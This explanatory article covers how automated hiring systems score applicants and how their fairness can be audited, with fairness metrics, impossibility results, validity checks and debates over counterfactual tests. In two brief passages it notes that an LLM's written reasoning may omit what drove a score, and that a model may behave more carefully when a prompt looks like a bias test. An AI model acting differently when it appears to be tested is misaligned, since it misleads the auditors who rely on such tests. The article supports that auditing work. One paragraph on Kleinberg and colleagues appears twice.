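# Checking whether an automated hiring system's decisions are fair and ethical

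## How automated hiring systems decide, and what can be checked

An automated hiring system is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, often before anyone at the employer has read their applications. The simplest systems consist of a few yes-or-no questions on a web form. The most elaborate use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read a whole résumé and return a score with a paragraph of explanation. Employers adopt these systems mainly to handle large numbers of applications. The *Key findings* from a 2026 review by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, include the example of a company that received around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

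SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, found in a December 2025 survey that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. That figure includes résumé parsing and interview scheduling as well as scoring, so the share whose software ranks applicants is presumably smaller. SHRM did not weight its sample to match employers at large.

Anti-discrimination law restricts how these systems may use protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Leaving a protected attribute off the application form does not stop it from influencing the decision, because applications contain many proxies, which are permitted pieces of information, such as a college or a club, that carry information about a protected attribute. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, point to names and spoken languages, which can correlate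 closely with migration background. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, add locations and word choice. They consider removing all such information infeasible and sometimes unwise, since much of it is inseparable from achievements that matter for the job.

### Where the criteria come from

The oldest systems apply rules that a person wrote. The ICO found employers opening their forms with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and a wrong answer ends the application. Other rules are more debatable. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany. Over 90% of the employers used recruiting software to do the first filtering or ranking of applicants, and most such systems excluded people for failing a single criterion, such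 as an unbroken record of full-time work, regardless of their other strengths. 88% of employers agreed that this screened out qualified people for skilled jobs. Fuller said in the Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021) that half of US companies filtered out applicants with work gaps of more than six months.

If a system rejects applicants with gaps in their work history, a checker can read that rule on the settings page, but finding out whom it removes takes more work. People who left a job to care for a child or recover from an illness have such gaps, so a gap can be a proxy for sex or disability.

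A machine learning system derives its criteria from past applications instead of following written rules. A developer labels each application with an outcome, such as whether the person got the job or how a manager later rated them. A training procedure then adjusts a formula until it predicts the label from the contents of the application. Anything in the old applications that correlates with the label can become a criterion, even if nobody chose it. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* gives the example of a tool trained on a company's previous successful hires for a role, all of them men in their mid- to late 40s.

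Labels that sound neutral can also introduce bias. A model that predicts how long people will stay in a job may rely on the length of their commute, and discrimination has shaped where people live, as Fabris and colleagues point out. The system's decisions also affect later training data, since an applicant it rejects never gets a performance rating.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the standard example of a hiring system learning a criterion that nobody chose. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms, and had them rate candidates from one to five stars. The models were trained on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down résumés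 containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon neutralized the terms it had found but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate through others, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

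Amazon's tool is now old, and it worked badly even apart from gender, producing almost random results. It is therefore poor evidence of how biased a working system would be today. But the same mechanism can still produce bias. The tool penalized women's colleges even though no one at Amazon wrote a rule telling it to.

A third design needs no past decisions from the employer. It compares the text of the résumé with the text of the job posting. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe the usual sequence. Software breaks the résumé into fields, and an embedding model then turns it into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The posting goes through the same process. If r is the list for the résumé and p the list for the posting, the score is their cosine similarity:

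similarity = (r · p) / (|r| |p|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The system sorts the applicants by this number and passes on the top few. An embedding should recognize that a "software developer" and a "software engineer" do the same job, which older keyword matching could miss. But the formula can't separate job-relevant similarities from irrelevant ones. A name at the top of the page changes r just as any other word does, so Wilson and Caliskan attached different names to the same résumés in their experiment and checked which ones landed in the top 10%.

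The newest systems use a language model that follows written instructions to assess résumés. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) describes one built for new-graduate hiring in Japan. Its prompt, the text the model receives before the résumé, has the usual parts. It gives the model the persona of an adviser with 25 years' experience, lists criteria such as stating achievements with numbers and making no grammatical errors, and includes a few example résumés with verdicts. It then tells the model to score content, structure and language from 0 to 10 and judge the résumé's overall quality as high or low. An employer can change any of these instructions or examples by editing the prompt.

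A language model used in hiring applies more than the written criteria. It is first trained to predict enormous amounts of raw text, including whatever that text implies about who does which job. Post-training then makes it follow instructions and human preferences. Both stages leave tendencies in how it judges candidates that don't appear in any prompt. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) treats these tendencies as implicit weights on the parts of a profile and estimates them with a method from labor economics, giving the model the recruiter's role in the experiments that economists run on human recruiters.

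### One application, from posting to shortlist

Most systems combine several of these designs. Suppose someone applies for a junior accounting job after taking eight months off work to care for a parent.

Hiring criteria are set before anyone applies. For example, a hiring manager might reuse last year's posting and add a line asking for recent experience with a certain program. Fuller and colleagues found that most companies add to old job descriptions in this way. If the system matches applications to the text of the posting, the added line affects the score, whether or not the job requires that experience.

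After the applicant passes the yes-or-no questions, a parser sorts the résumé into jobs and dates, and a model produces a "fit" score using criteria from its training labels or its prompt. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, these scores also depend on weights that the recruiter sets for features such as being adaptable or resourceful. In an earlier round of audits, the ICO (2024) found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name.

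An applicant who scores below a set cut-off can then be rejected before a human recruiter looks at the application, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The cut-off is also a criterion, and it determines how much the others matter. If it is 60, a two-point penalty for the gap leads to rejection for an applicant who would otherwise have scored 61, but doesn't change the outcome for one who would have scored 85.

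Even when employers have a person review the system's scores, that person may add little. The ICO describes a manager who sees each candidate marked red, amber or green, reads the green applications, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the full report of the 2026 review, concludes that many employers who believe a human is deciding are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Its evidence comes from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk, so it cannot show how common this is.

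The parts often come from different companies, which makes faults hard to find. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that bias can arise from how components interact. A parser that is unbiased on its own may still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. In the accounting example, the parser accurately records the eight months as a blank. The ranker gives a little credit for continuous experience, which many employers would defend, and the cut-off happens to fall where that credit decides the outcome.

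### Four questions inside the word "fair"

Someone checking whether an automated hiring system is fair can ask who it selects, what would change its decisions, and what reasons it gives for them. If the system uses a language model, they can also ask what the model represents internally. A reassuring answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

A hiring system can advance men and women at the same rate while treating individual applicants unequally. Suppose the women applying for a job are better qualified than the men by five points on average, and the system deducts five points from every woman. If the scores are otherwise spread alike, both groups advance at the same rate, but some women lose places that men with the same records would have got. Conversely, a system that never sees names and gives identical résumés identical scores will still advance one group less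 often if it requires a degree that fewer people in that group hold.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is also model output, and it can leave out something that affected a candidate's score, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

Gender differences can be clearer in some of a model's outputs than in others. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Each model estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short rationale. The male versions got a higher average salary, by about 1% to 3%, from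 every model and under both recruiter personas tested. The rationales described the female versions more warmly and with fewer words for drive and competence. The job lists tilted only slightly, toward management for men, so an audit of those lists alone would have found little. The differences in the rationales largely followed the résumés' descriptive wording. For salary, where the researchers could detect an effect of name, honorific and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

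While a neural network processes an input, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a pattern in them that tracks a concept such as gender, but this does not show that the model used the concept to score an applicant. A model has to represent gender somewhere to write "she" in the right places, but that information may not affect the score.

A hiring system can act in line with a norm without using that norm as a criterion. A screener that scores accountants only on years of certified experience will treat a man and a woman with equal experience alike, but nothing in it refers to equal treatment. If the employer adds a bonus for unbroken employment, the screener will apply it just as consistently, even if it disadvantages women. A language model may score two names alike because the parser deleted them, because post-training taught it to be careful when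 a prompt looks like a test of bias, or because it gives real weight to treating applicants equally. A test that only swaps names can't distinguish these causes, because they all lead to the same scores. To distinguish them, a test needs new inputs, such as applications in which a club membership reveals the same information as the name.

Keita and colleagues cite earlier work on models that pass explicit tests of bias but still show stereotyped preferences when they compare two candidates. Even an employer who cares only about a system's behavior therefore has a reason to ask what causes it, because the cause determines how far the employer can trust a passed test to hold for future applicants.

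### What each kind of access allows

Which of these questions a checker can answer depends on what the vendor and the employer will hand over.

| Access | What it lets a checker do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send in invented applications, change one detail and compare the scores; collect the stated reasons | Who gets selected among real applicants; what the model represents |
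| Applicant data (real applications, decisions, and applicants' answers about their own sex, race and so on) | Compare how often each group advances | What caused any difference |
| Model weights (the numbers that training fixed inside the model) | Read the activations, alter them and see whether the decision changes | What the parser, the settings and the cut-off do with the score |

Auditors call the first of these black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum any audit should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and because auditors can repeat a query as often as they like. Earlier that year, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors should also see the weights and activations, along with what it calls outside-the-box information (documentation, training data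 and details of deployment). For a hiring system, that would include the labels and the prompt, where someone may have written down a criterion.

Few people have all the information needed to audit a hiring system. The employer has the applicants' data but usually cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm, and the vendor may never learn whom its customers hired. Outside researchers often have neither the data nor the algorithm, which is why Wilson and Caliskan used openly available models as stand-ins for commercial products. An employer can still test its complete pipeline, including the parser and cut-off, by submitting invented applications and checking which ones get through. This doesn't require source code, though the employer may not be able to tell which vendor is responsible for a problem. Sharma and Molamohammadi's claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system,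 even with full cooperation, therefore seems too strong.

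## Turning an ethical norm into a statement that can be tested

To test whether hiring software is "fair", someone has to specify which applicants to compare, what must be equal between them, and how large a difference is acceptable. All the common norms can be stated in a testable form, but each loses something that people care about when they appeal to the norm.

A few symbols make the forms easier to compare. D is the system's decision, which is 1 if the applicant advances and 0 if the applicant is rejected. A is the applicant's group, x is everything else in the application, and S is the score. Y is 1 if the applicant is in fact qualified and 0 if not. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the selection rate of group a.

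### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

Equal treatment means that the decision stays the same when only the protected attribute changes:

D(x, a) = D(x, a′)

The norm "do not discriminate against women" can be tested if it is restated as "an application gets the same score under a woman's name as under a man's." A checker can test this by submitting one application under both names, but the test covers only what the checker changes. A system that deducts points for career gaps can still pass, because men with gaps lose the same points, even if more women than men have gaps.

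Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a more demanding version in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the individual belonged to a different group, with the consequences of group membership changed as well. If the accounting applicant who took eight months off is a woman, she might never have taken the leave had she been a man, so the deduction for the gap can count as unfair. To test this, a checker has to construct the application she would have submitted as a man from a model of how sex affects careers, and people disagree about such models.

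Equal selection rates need no model of this kind:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity requires a hiring system to select applicants from different groups at equal rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment. Auditors usually report it as an impact ratio, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, and US enforcement guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The measure ignores qualifications, so an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and selecting the same share of women at random.

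### Equal chances and equal scores

To take qualifications into account, a checker can compare only the qualified applicants in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A system's false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants it rejects, so this statement requires equal false-negative rates across groups. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it advances. Chouldechova's "error rate balance" requires both rates to be equal across groups.

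A related measure sorts applicants into bands by qualification and compares selection rates within each band. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) translates the views of people involved in hiring into metrics. It includes this measure but warns that comparing only similarly qualified applicants might itself add unfairness. If one group had less access to training, comparing only people who completed it hides that disadvantage. Another, practical problem is that employers rarely find out whether the people they rejected could have done the job.

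A fourth norm concerns the score. A 70 should mean the same thing whoever receives it:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

A hiring score is calibrated if, in each group, it matches the share of applicants with that score who would do well in the job. If a score of 0.7 meant less for one group, recruiters would have a reason to treat equal scores unequally. But a system can easily pass this test and still make bad decisions. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a score can appear calibrated because it ignores information, and relates this to redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods. For example, suppose 100 people from one group apply. Half hold a certificate, and 80% of those would do well in the job, compared with 20% of the rest. A system that ignores the certificate gives everyone a score of 0.5, which is calibrated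 because 50 of the 100 would do well. With a cut-off of 0.6, the system rejects all of them, including the 40 certificate holders who would have done well.

### When the norms conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfect selector advances exactly those 90 people. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. To equalize the rates without changing the total, the employer has to advance 45 people from each group. Even if it advances qualified people first, it rejects 15 qualified applicants in the first group and advances 15 unqualified ones in the second.

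Real selectors make mistakes, which creates a further conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions, stated here for hiring:

- Within each group, a share z of the people whose score is z are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

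"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three fairness conditions. Within each group, the score must match the share of people with that score who are qualified. Qualified people must have the same average score in every group, and so must unqualified people. The paper proves that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups contain the same share of qualified people. Accepting approximate fairness doesn't help much, because a method that nearly meets the conditions must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to human recruiters as well as software.

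Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, and the algebra is short. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. In a group of N applicants:

qualified and advanced = N × p × (1 − FNR)

unqualified and advanced = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Among the people the system advances, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

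(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the two groups in the example get:

first group: 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 30%

second group: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 8.6%

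In the first group, the system advances 48 of the 60 qualified applicants and 12 of the 40 unqualified ones. In the second, it advances 24 of the 30 qualified applicants and 6 of the 70 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant is therefore three and a half times as likely to advance in the first group (30% versus 8.6%). The system could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 8.6% and keep its PPV (the share of advanced applicants who are qualified) at 0.8, but only by rejecting 77% of the group's qualified applicants.

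Chouldechova's data came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its critics pointed to unequal error rates and its vendor to equal predictive value, and both were accurate. The conflict is somewhat less serious in hiring, where a false positive is an unqualified person who gets an interview, than in court, where it is a person wrongly labeled dangerous. An employer can reasonably insist on equal false-negative rates and an equal PPV, as in the example, and tolerate unequal false-positive rates. Unqualified applicants from one group would then get interviews more often than those from the other. The impact ratio would also remain 0.5, and only a different view of who is qualified, or a decision to give selection rates priority, would change it.

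### "Qualified" is a measurement

The example assumed the figures of 60 and 30, but in practice someone has to produce them. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat qualities such as teacher effectiveness as constructs, which people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. They argue that many unfair outcomes come from a mismatch between the construct and what is measured in its place. Their clearest example is a US healthcare model that used patients' costs to measure their need for care. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less at the same level of need, and they made up only 18% of the patients selected for extra help.

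Managers' ratings, a common stand-in for job performance, can go wrong in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach would first ask whether a rating is reliable, which means that it stays the same if the person hasn't changed. They cite an experienced New York teacher whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 a year later. Then comes validity, which they divide into seven aspects. Applied to ratings of accountants, these become the following questions:

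- Face validity: do the ratings look plausible to people who know the staff?
- Content validity: do they cover the whole job, or only the part that managers see?
- Convergent validity: do they agree with other good measures, such as audited error rates?
- Discriminant validity: do they also track something unrelated, such as sharing the manager's background?
- Predictive validity: do they predict related outcomes that didn't go into them, such as client retention?
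- Hypothesis validity: do they fit what is already known, for instance that new accountants improve with practice?
- Consequential validity: what does using them do? Staff may start refusing difficult clients to protect their ratings.

The answers can reverse the conclusion of a fairness test. If managers overlook half of the good workers in the second group, that group actually has 60 qualified applicants. The "perfect" selector then rejects 30 of them, and its impact ratio of 0.5 reflects the managers' error. An audit that compares false-negative rates using the same ratings will not detect this error.

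### Job relevance

A norm of job relevance has two parts: relevant qualifications should affect the decision, and irrelevant details should not. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made both testable without data on anyone's performance. From each of 186 job postings they generated a résumé that met every requirement. They then made a weaker version by removing required qualifications and a stronger one by adding preferred ones. Because each stronger résumé contains everything in the weaker one plus something more, the right answer is known:

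criterion validity = share of unequal pairs in which the system picks the stronger résumé

discriminant validity = share of equally qualified pairs in which the system declines to choose

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the stronger résumé in 96% of pairs, and many of the other models did not exceed 95%. The models often chose between equally qualified candidates when they could have declined. That alone isn't evidence of bias, since the choices could be random. Castleman and colleagues therefore check whether each group is chosen about half the time when the system has to choose.

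These pairs are easier than most real ones, because few applicants have everything a rival has and more. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient. The test also shows only whether the system follows the posting, including any needless requirement in it. Someone who knows the work has to judge separately whether the posting describes the job.

### Arbitrary decisions and shared rejection

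Applicants can also object to a decision for reasons unrelated to their group. At a minimum, they can expect the same answer if the employer runs the same application again. If a system advances an applicant in a share q of runs, two runs give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). That probability is 50% for an applicant who advances in half of the runs and 18% for one who advances in 90% of them.

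Small changes in presentation shouldn't matter either. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measures this with a flip rate. The system scores two résumés separately and the higher score wins. The researchers then change how the résumés are presented but not the competence they describe, and count how often the winner changes:

flip rate = changed winners / all comparisons

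Separate scoring matters because models that see two résumés together are sensitive to their order. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés and found that the order in which two résumés appeared significantly affected which one the model chose. The same models showed little or no bias by name, so a system can pass a test for name bias and still base its decisions partly on résumé order. Numerical scores also generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did.

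A perfectly repeatable system can still be unfair. One that rejects everyone with a seven-letter surname gives the same answer every time. Consistent systems can also disagree with each other. When Xu and colleagues had three language models judge the same résumés, the final verdicts differed on 39% of them. The outcome for many applicants may therefore depend on which model the employer bought.

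Being underrated by one system is less serious if employers use different models, because the applicant can try elsewhere. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) uses Creel and Hellman's term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system that makes uniform judgments across much of a sector, so that people face the same arbitrary decisions repeatedly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesizes that outcomes become more alike even when systems share only components. This matters for hiring systems that use language models, since competing vendors may build on the same one.

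Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured shared rejection in real decisions. Their data covered 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. For applicants to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, they compared two quantities:

observed rate = share of applicants whom all k positions rejected

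baseline rate = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If positions made their decisions independently, some applicants would still be rejected everywhere they applied, and that share is the baseline. The average position rejected about 42% of its applicants. At that rate, independent decisions would leave about 3% of people applying to four positions, and about 0.02% of people applying to ten, rejected by all of them. The observed figures were 10% and 4%. The proper baseline uses each position's own rejection rate, and the observed share exceeded it for every number of applications. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several companies.

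Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, though not everywhere, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

It is harder to tell how much of this is arbitrary. Some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, and separate human recruiters would also agree about them, so independence is a strict standard. Bommasani and colleagues answer with data from an earlier experiment with fictitious applicants at 108 large US companies, where total rejections matched the baseline. But that experiment made its résumés equally appealing by design, so the employers had little basis for agreeing on which applicants were weaker.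 The comparison therefore doesn't show that human screening of real applicants would also match the baseline.

Critics of the worry about shared hiring algorithms also ask what the harm is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on who ends up with a job instead of who passes a screen. These differ because someone who passes ten employers' screens can still take only one job. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), by contrast, treats a shared screen as a bottleneck that can exclude the same people from many opportunities. It also notes that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each employer alone. An employer cannot tell from its own records how often several employers reject the same people, but the vendor can, so an employer that cares about this has to ask for the figure when it buys the system.

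### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

A test of equal treatment compares an applicant with someone who differs only in, say, race. Some scholars deny that this comparison makes sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action, and that a counterfactual comparison therefore can't detect it. On this view, detecting discrimination requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

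*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the point through graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied, but the gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to competitive ones. The usual analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate causes, and estimates the effect of sex with department held fixed. This assumes modularity, meaning that each causal link can change without altering the others.

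Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the assumption for sex. They argue that social patterns, such as math being "a male-y thing", are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in society, much as the Pope's role is part of what Catholicism is. By contrast, an employer who turned away people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but would not commit the special wrong of discrimination, because no wider pattern of treatment depends on earlobes. If social patterns give sex discrimination its meaning, an analysis that holds them all fixed removes what it is meant to study. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that counterfactual fairness might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

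One reply, from Greiner and Rubin (2011), is that tests change the employer's perception of race and not race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) agrees that the question is not what would have happened had the applicant lived a whole life as a member of another race, but objects that a checker doesn't need to know who perceived what, or when. In Weinberger's account, the test manipulates a signal. Changing a name is informative because employers take names as evidence of race, and whether something counts as such a signal is partly a social and ethical question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) returned to the perception view, which they describe as the predominant one, and pointed out that it matters a great deal if courts equate its results with discrimination.

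Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. A bird trained to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. These are the same cause at two levels of detail, since no one can change the color from red to blue without changing the shade. On this account, race similarly consists of lower-level features, and it causes a worse outcome if changing those features does. The account doesn't settle which features belong to race, but a checker must list them to apply it.

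To test whether a hiring system lowers applicants' scores because of race, a checker should try several names, clubs and colleges that signal the same race. If nearly all of them lower the score by a similar amount, race is a good description of the cause. If only one name does, the cause may be something peculiar to that name.

For software, the objection seems to have more force against a negative finding than a positive one. The system receives only text, so changing one name is a clear operation, and if the score drops, the name mattered. If the scores don't change, the checker has learned that the name had no detectable effect with the rest of the application fixed. Treating that as proof of no discrimination assumes that the rest of the application has nothing to do with race.

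Path-specific definitions try to make this assumption explicit. The checker draws the routes by which an attribute can reach the decision and marks each as fair or unfair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) calls a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only. The unfair effect is then an average difference in scores:

unfair effect = E[S with A changed along the unfair paths] − E[S with A unchanged]

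In the accounting example, suppose a female name lowers an applicant's score by one point and a career gap lowers it by four, and that 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap. Career gaps then lower women's average score by 0.8 points more than men's. An employer who regards a gap as evidence of outdated skills counts only the one point for the name as unfair, but one who regards the deduction as a penalty for caring for relatives adds the 0.8 points, for a total of 1.8. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that if every path counts as unfair, the definition is the same as counterfactual fairness.

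The mathematics doesn't determine which paths to mark. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) makes that choice depend on the domain and its ethical standards. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the method still works by switching race between white and black at the top of a diagram, so it keeps the assumption Kohler-Hausmann objects to. But the method does at least make the ethical choice explicit, which lets other people dispute it.

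### Ignoring groups or reducing disadvantage

These definitions reflect two views of what fair hiring is for. On one view, an employer should judge each applicant without regard to group. The 15 qualified people it rejects to equalize selection rates have a real complaint on this view, since each would have been selected as a member of the other group. They didn't cause the difference in qualifications, and someone else's disadvantage is a poor reason to reject them. US law partly reflects this view. Mossé and colleagues quote a 2020 Supreme Court decision in which the test for discrimination is to change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes.

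On the other view, ignoring groups leaves existing disadvantages in place and lets employers pass them on. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (2022) adds that when many applicants compete for one opening, the winner comes from the extreme top of the distribution, so groups with the same average can have very different chances. Suppose both groups average 50 points on a bell-shaped curve, with standard deviations of 10 and 8. About 0.6% of the first group scores above 75, against 0.09% of the second. A small difference in spread, which might come from unequal access to elite internships, produces a sevenfold difference at the top, even though the hiring rule doesn't use group membership.

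Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes like this are about values and that presenting them as mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects. The dispute is also a current political issue. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 US executive order put the theory of disparate impact under scrutiny.

The two views do overlap in practice. An employer can study selection rates by group, find that the deduction for career gaps excludes many women and does not predict how well they work, and drop it for everyone. No applicant is then treated differently because of sex. People who care about either norm can support this, although a strict advocate of ignoring groups may still object to the employer's motive for looking. The two sides still disagree about criteria that exclude many people from one group but do predict performance.

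### Disability and the right to contest a decision

Treating all applicants identically can be unfair to those with disabilities. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) describes a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 have disabilities and five use a screen reader or magnifier. If the online test works badly with those tools, the five answer slowly and fail, even though the system has no information about disability.

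Selection rates would hardly reveal this. Suppose the employer advances 20% of everyone else, including nine of the other 45 disabled applicants. The selection rate for disabled applicants is then 9 out of 50, or 18%, and the impact ratio is 0.9. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) explains that group measures need neat categories, and that disabilities vary too much to form one. Employers also often lack the data, because US law bars them from asking applicants about disabilities.

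The closest testable norm is that an applicant's score should reflect the skill and not the format of the test:

S(skill k, format that suits the applicant) = S(skill k, standard format for other applicants)

Accommodating disabled applicants requires treating people differently, for instance by giving one applicant more time or using speech recognition adapted to a stutter. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* reports that many practitioners hesitate to build differential treatment into a system because they fear this is itself unlawful discrimination. The formula also depends on k, which the employer is trying to find out. A checker can have disabled testers complete the assessment and record whether applicants learn about adjustments before they start, how many requests the employer grants, and how long that takes.

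*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) makes a related criticism of measures that count only who gets what. Giving every group the same access to an application test can look fair even if nobody can ask for an adjustment, reach a person, or challenge the result. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* retells the case of Kyle Behm, which shows why these options matter. Firms repeatedly rejected Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition.

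The ability to understand and contest a decision is the hardest of these norms to turn into a number. Part of it is testable. If the employer tells an applicant that the reason for rejection was a missing certificate, then adding the certificate to the application should change the decision:

D(x with the stated reason removed) = 1

Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions and justifications often diverge, so a reason can sound sensible without matching the decision. A checker can also count how many rejected applicants ask for a review, how long they wait, and how often the reviewer reverses the decision. But a low reversal rate may mean either that the decisions were good or that the reviewers approve everything, and these counts don't show whether rejected applicants felt able to object.

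### A specification for one job

The table below is an invented example for the junior accounting job. The employer uses a language model to score résumés and rejects applicants who score below 60.

| Norm | Measure | Tolerance | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Callback gap when only names or clubs change, for each signal separately | 1 percentage point in either direction | Board, with legal advice |
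| Job relevance | Share of pairs in which the résumé with an extra listed qualification scores higher | At least 97% | Finance manager, after striking requirements that new staff can learn on the job |
| Equal chances for the qualified | Difference in false-negative rates, using two accountants' blind grades of a random sample that includes rejected applicants | 5 percentage points | Finance manager and HR director |
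| Equal selection rates | Impact ratio by sex and by race, for this job alone | Below 0.9 starts a review of the criteria | HR director and staff representatives |
| Non-arbitrariness | Share of decisions that change on a second run or in a new layout | 2%, and a person reads every application scoring 57 to 63 | HR director |
| Accommodation | Adjustment requests granted or answered with a reason before the assessment | All, within five working days | Panel of disabled employees |
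| Contestability | Share of sampled rejections in which fixing the stated reason changes the decision; waiting time for a human review | At least 95%; ten working days | Board and staff representatives |

The employer left equal meaning of scores out of the table because it will never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and it hires too few accountants to test the scores on them alone. It also left out shared rejection, but the vendor's contract requires a yearly figure for it.

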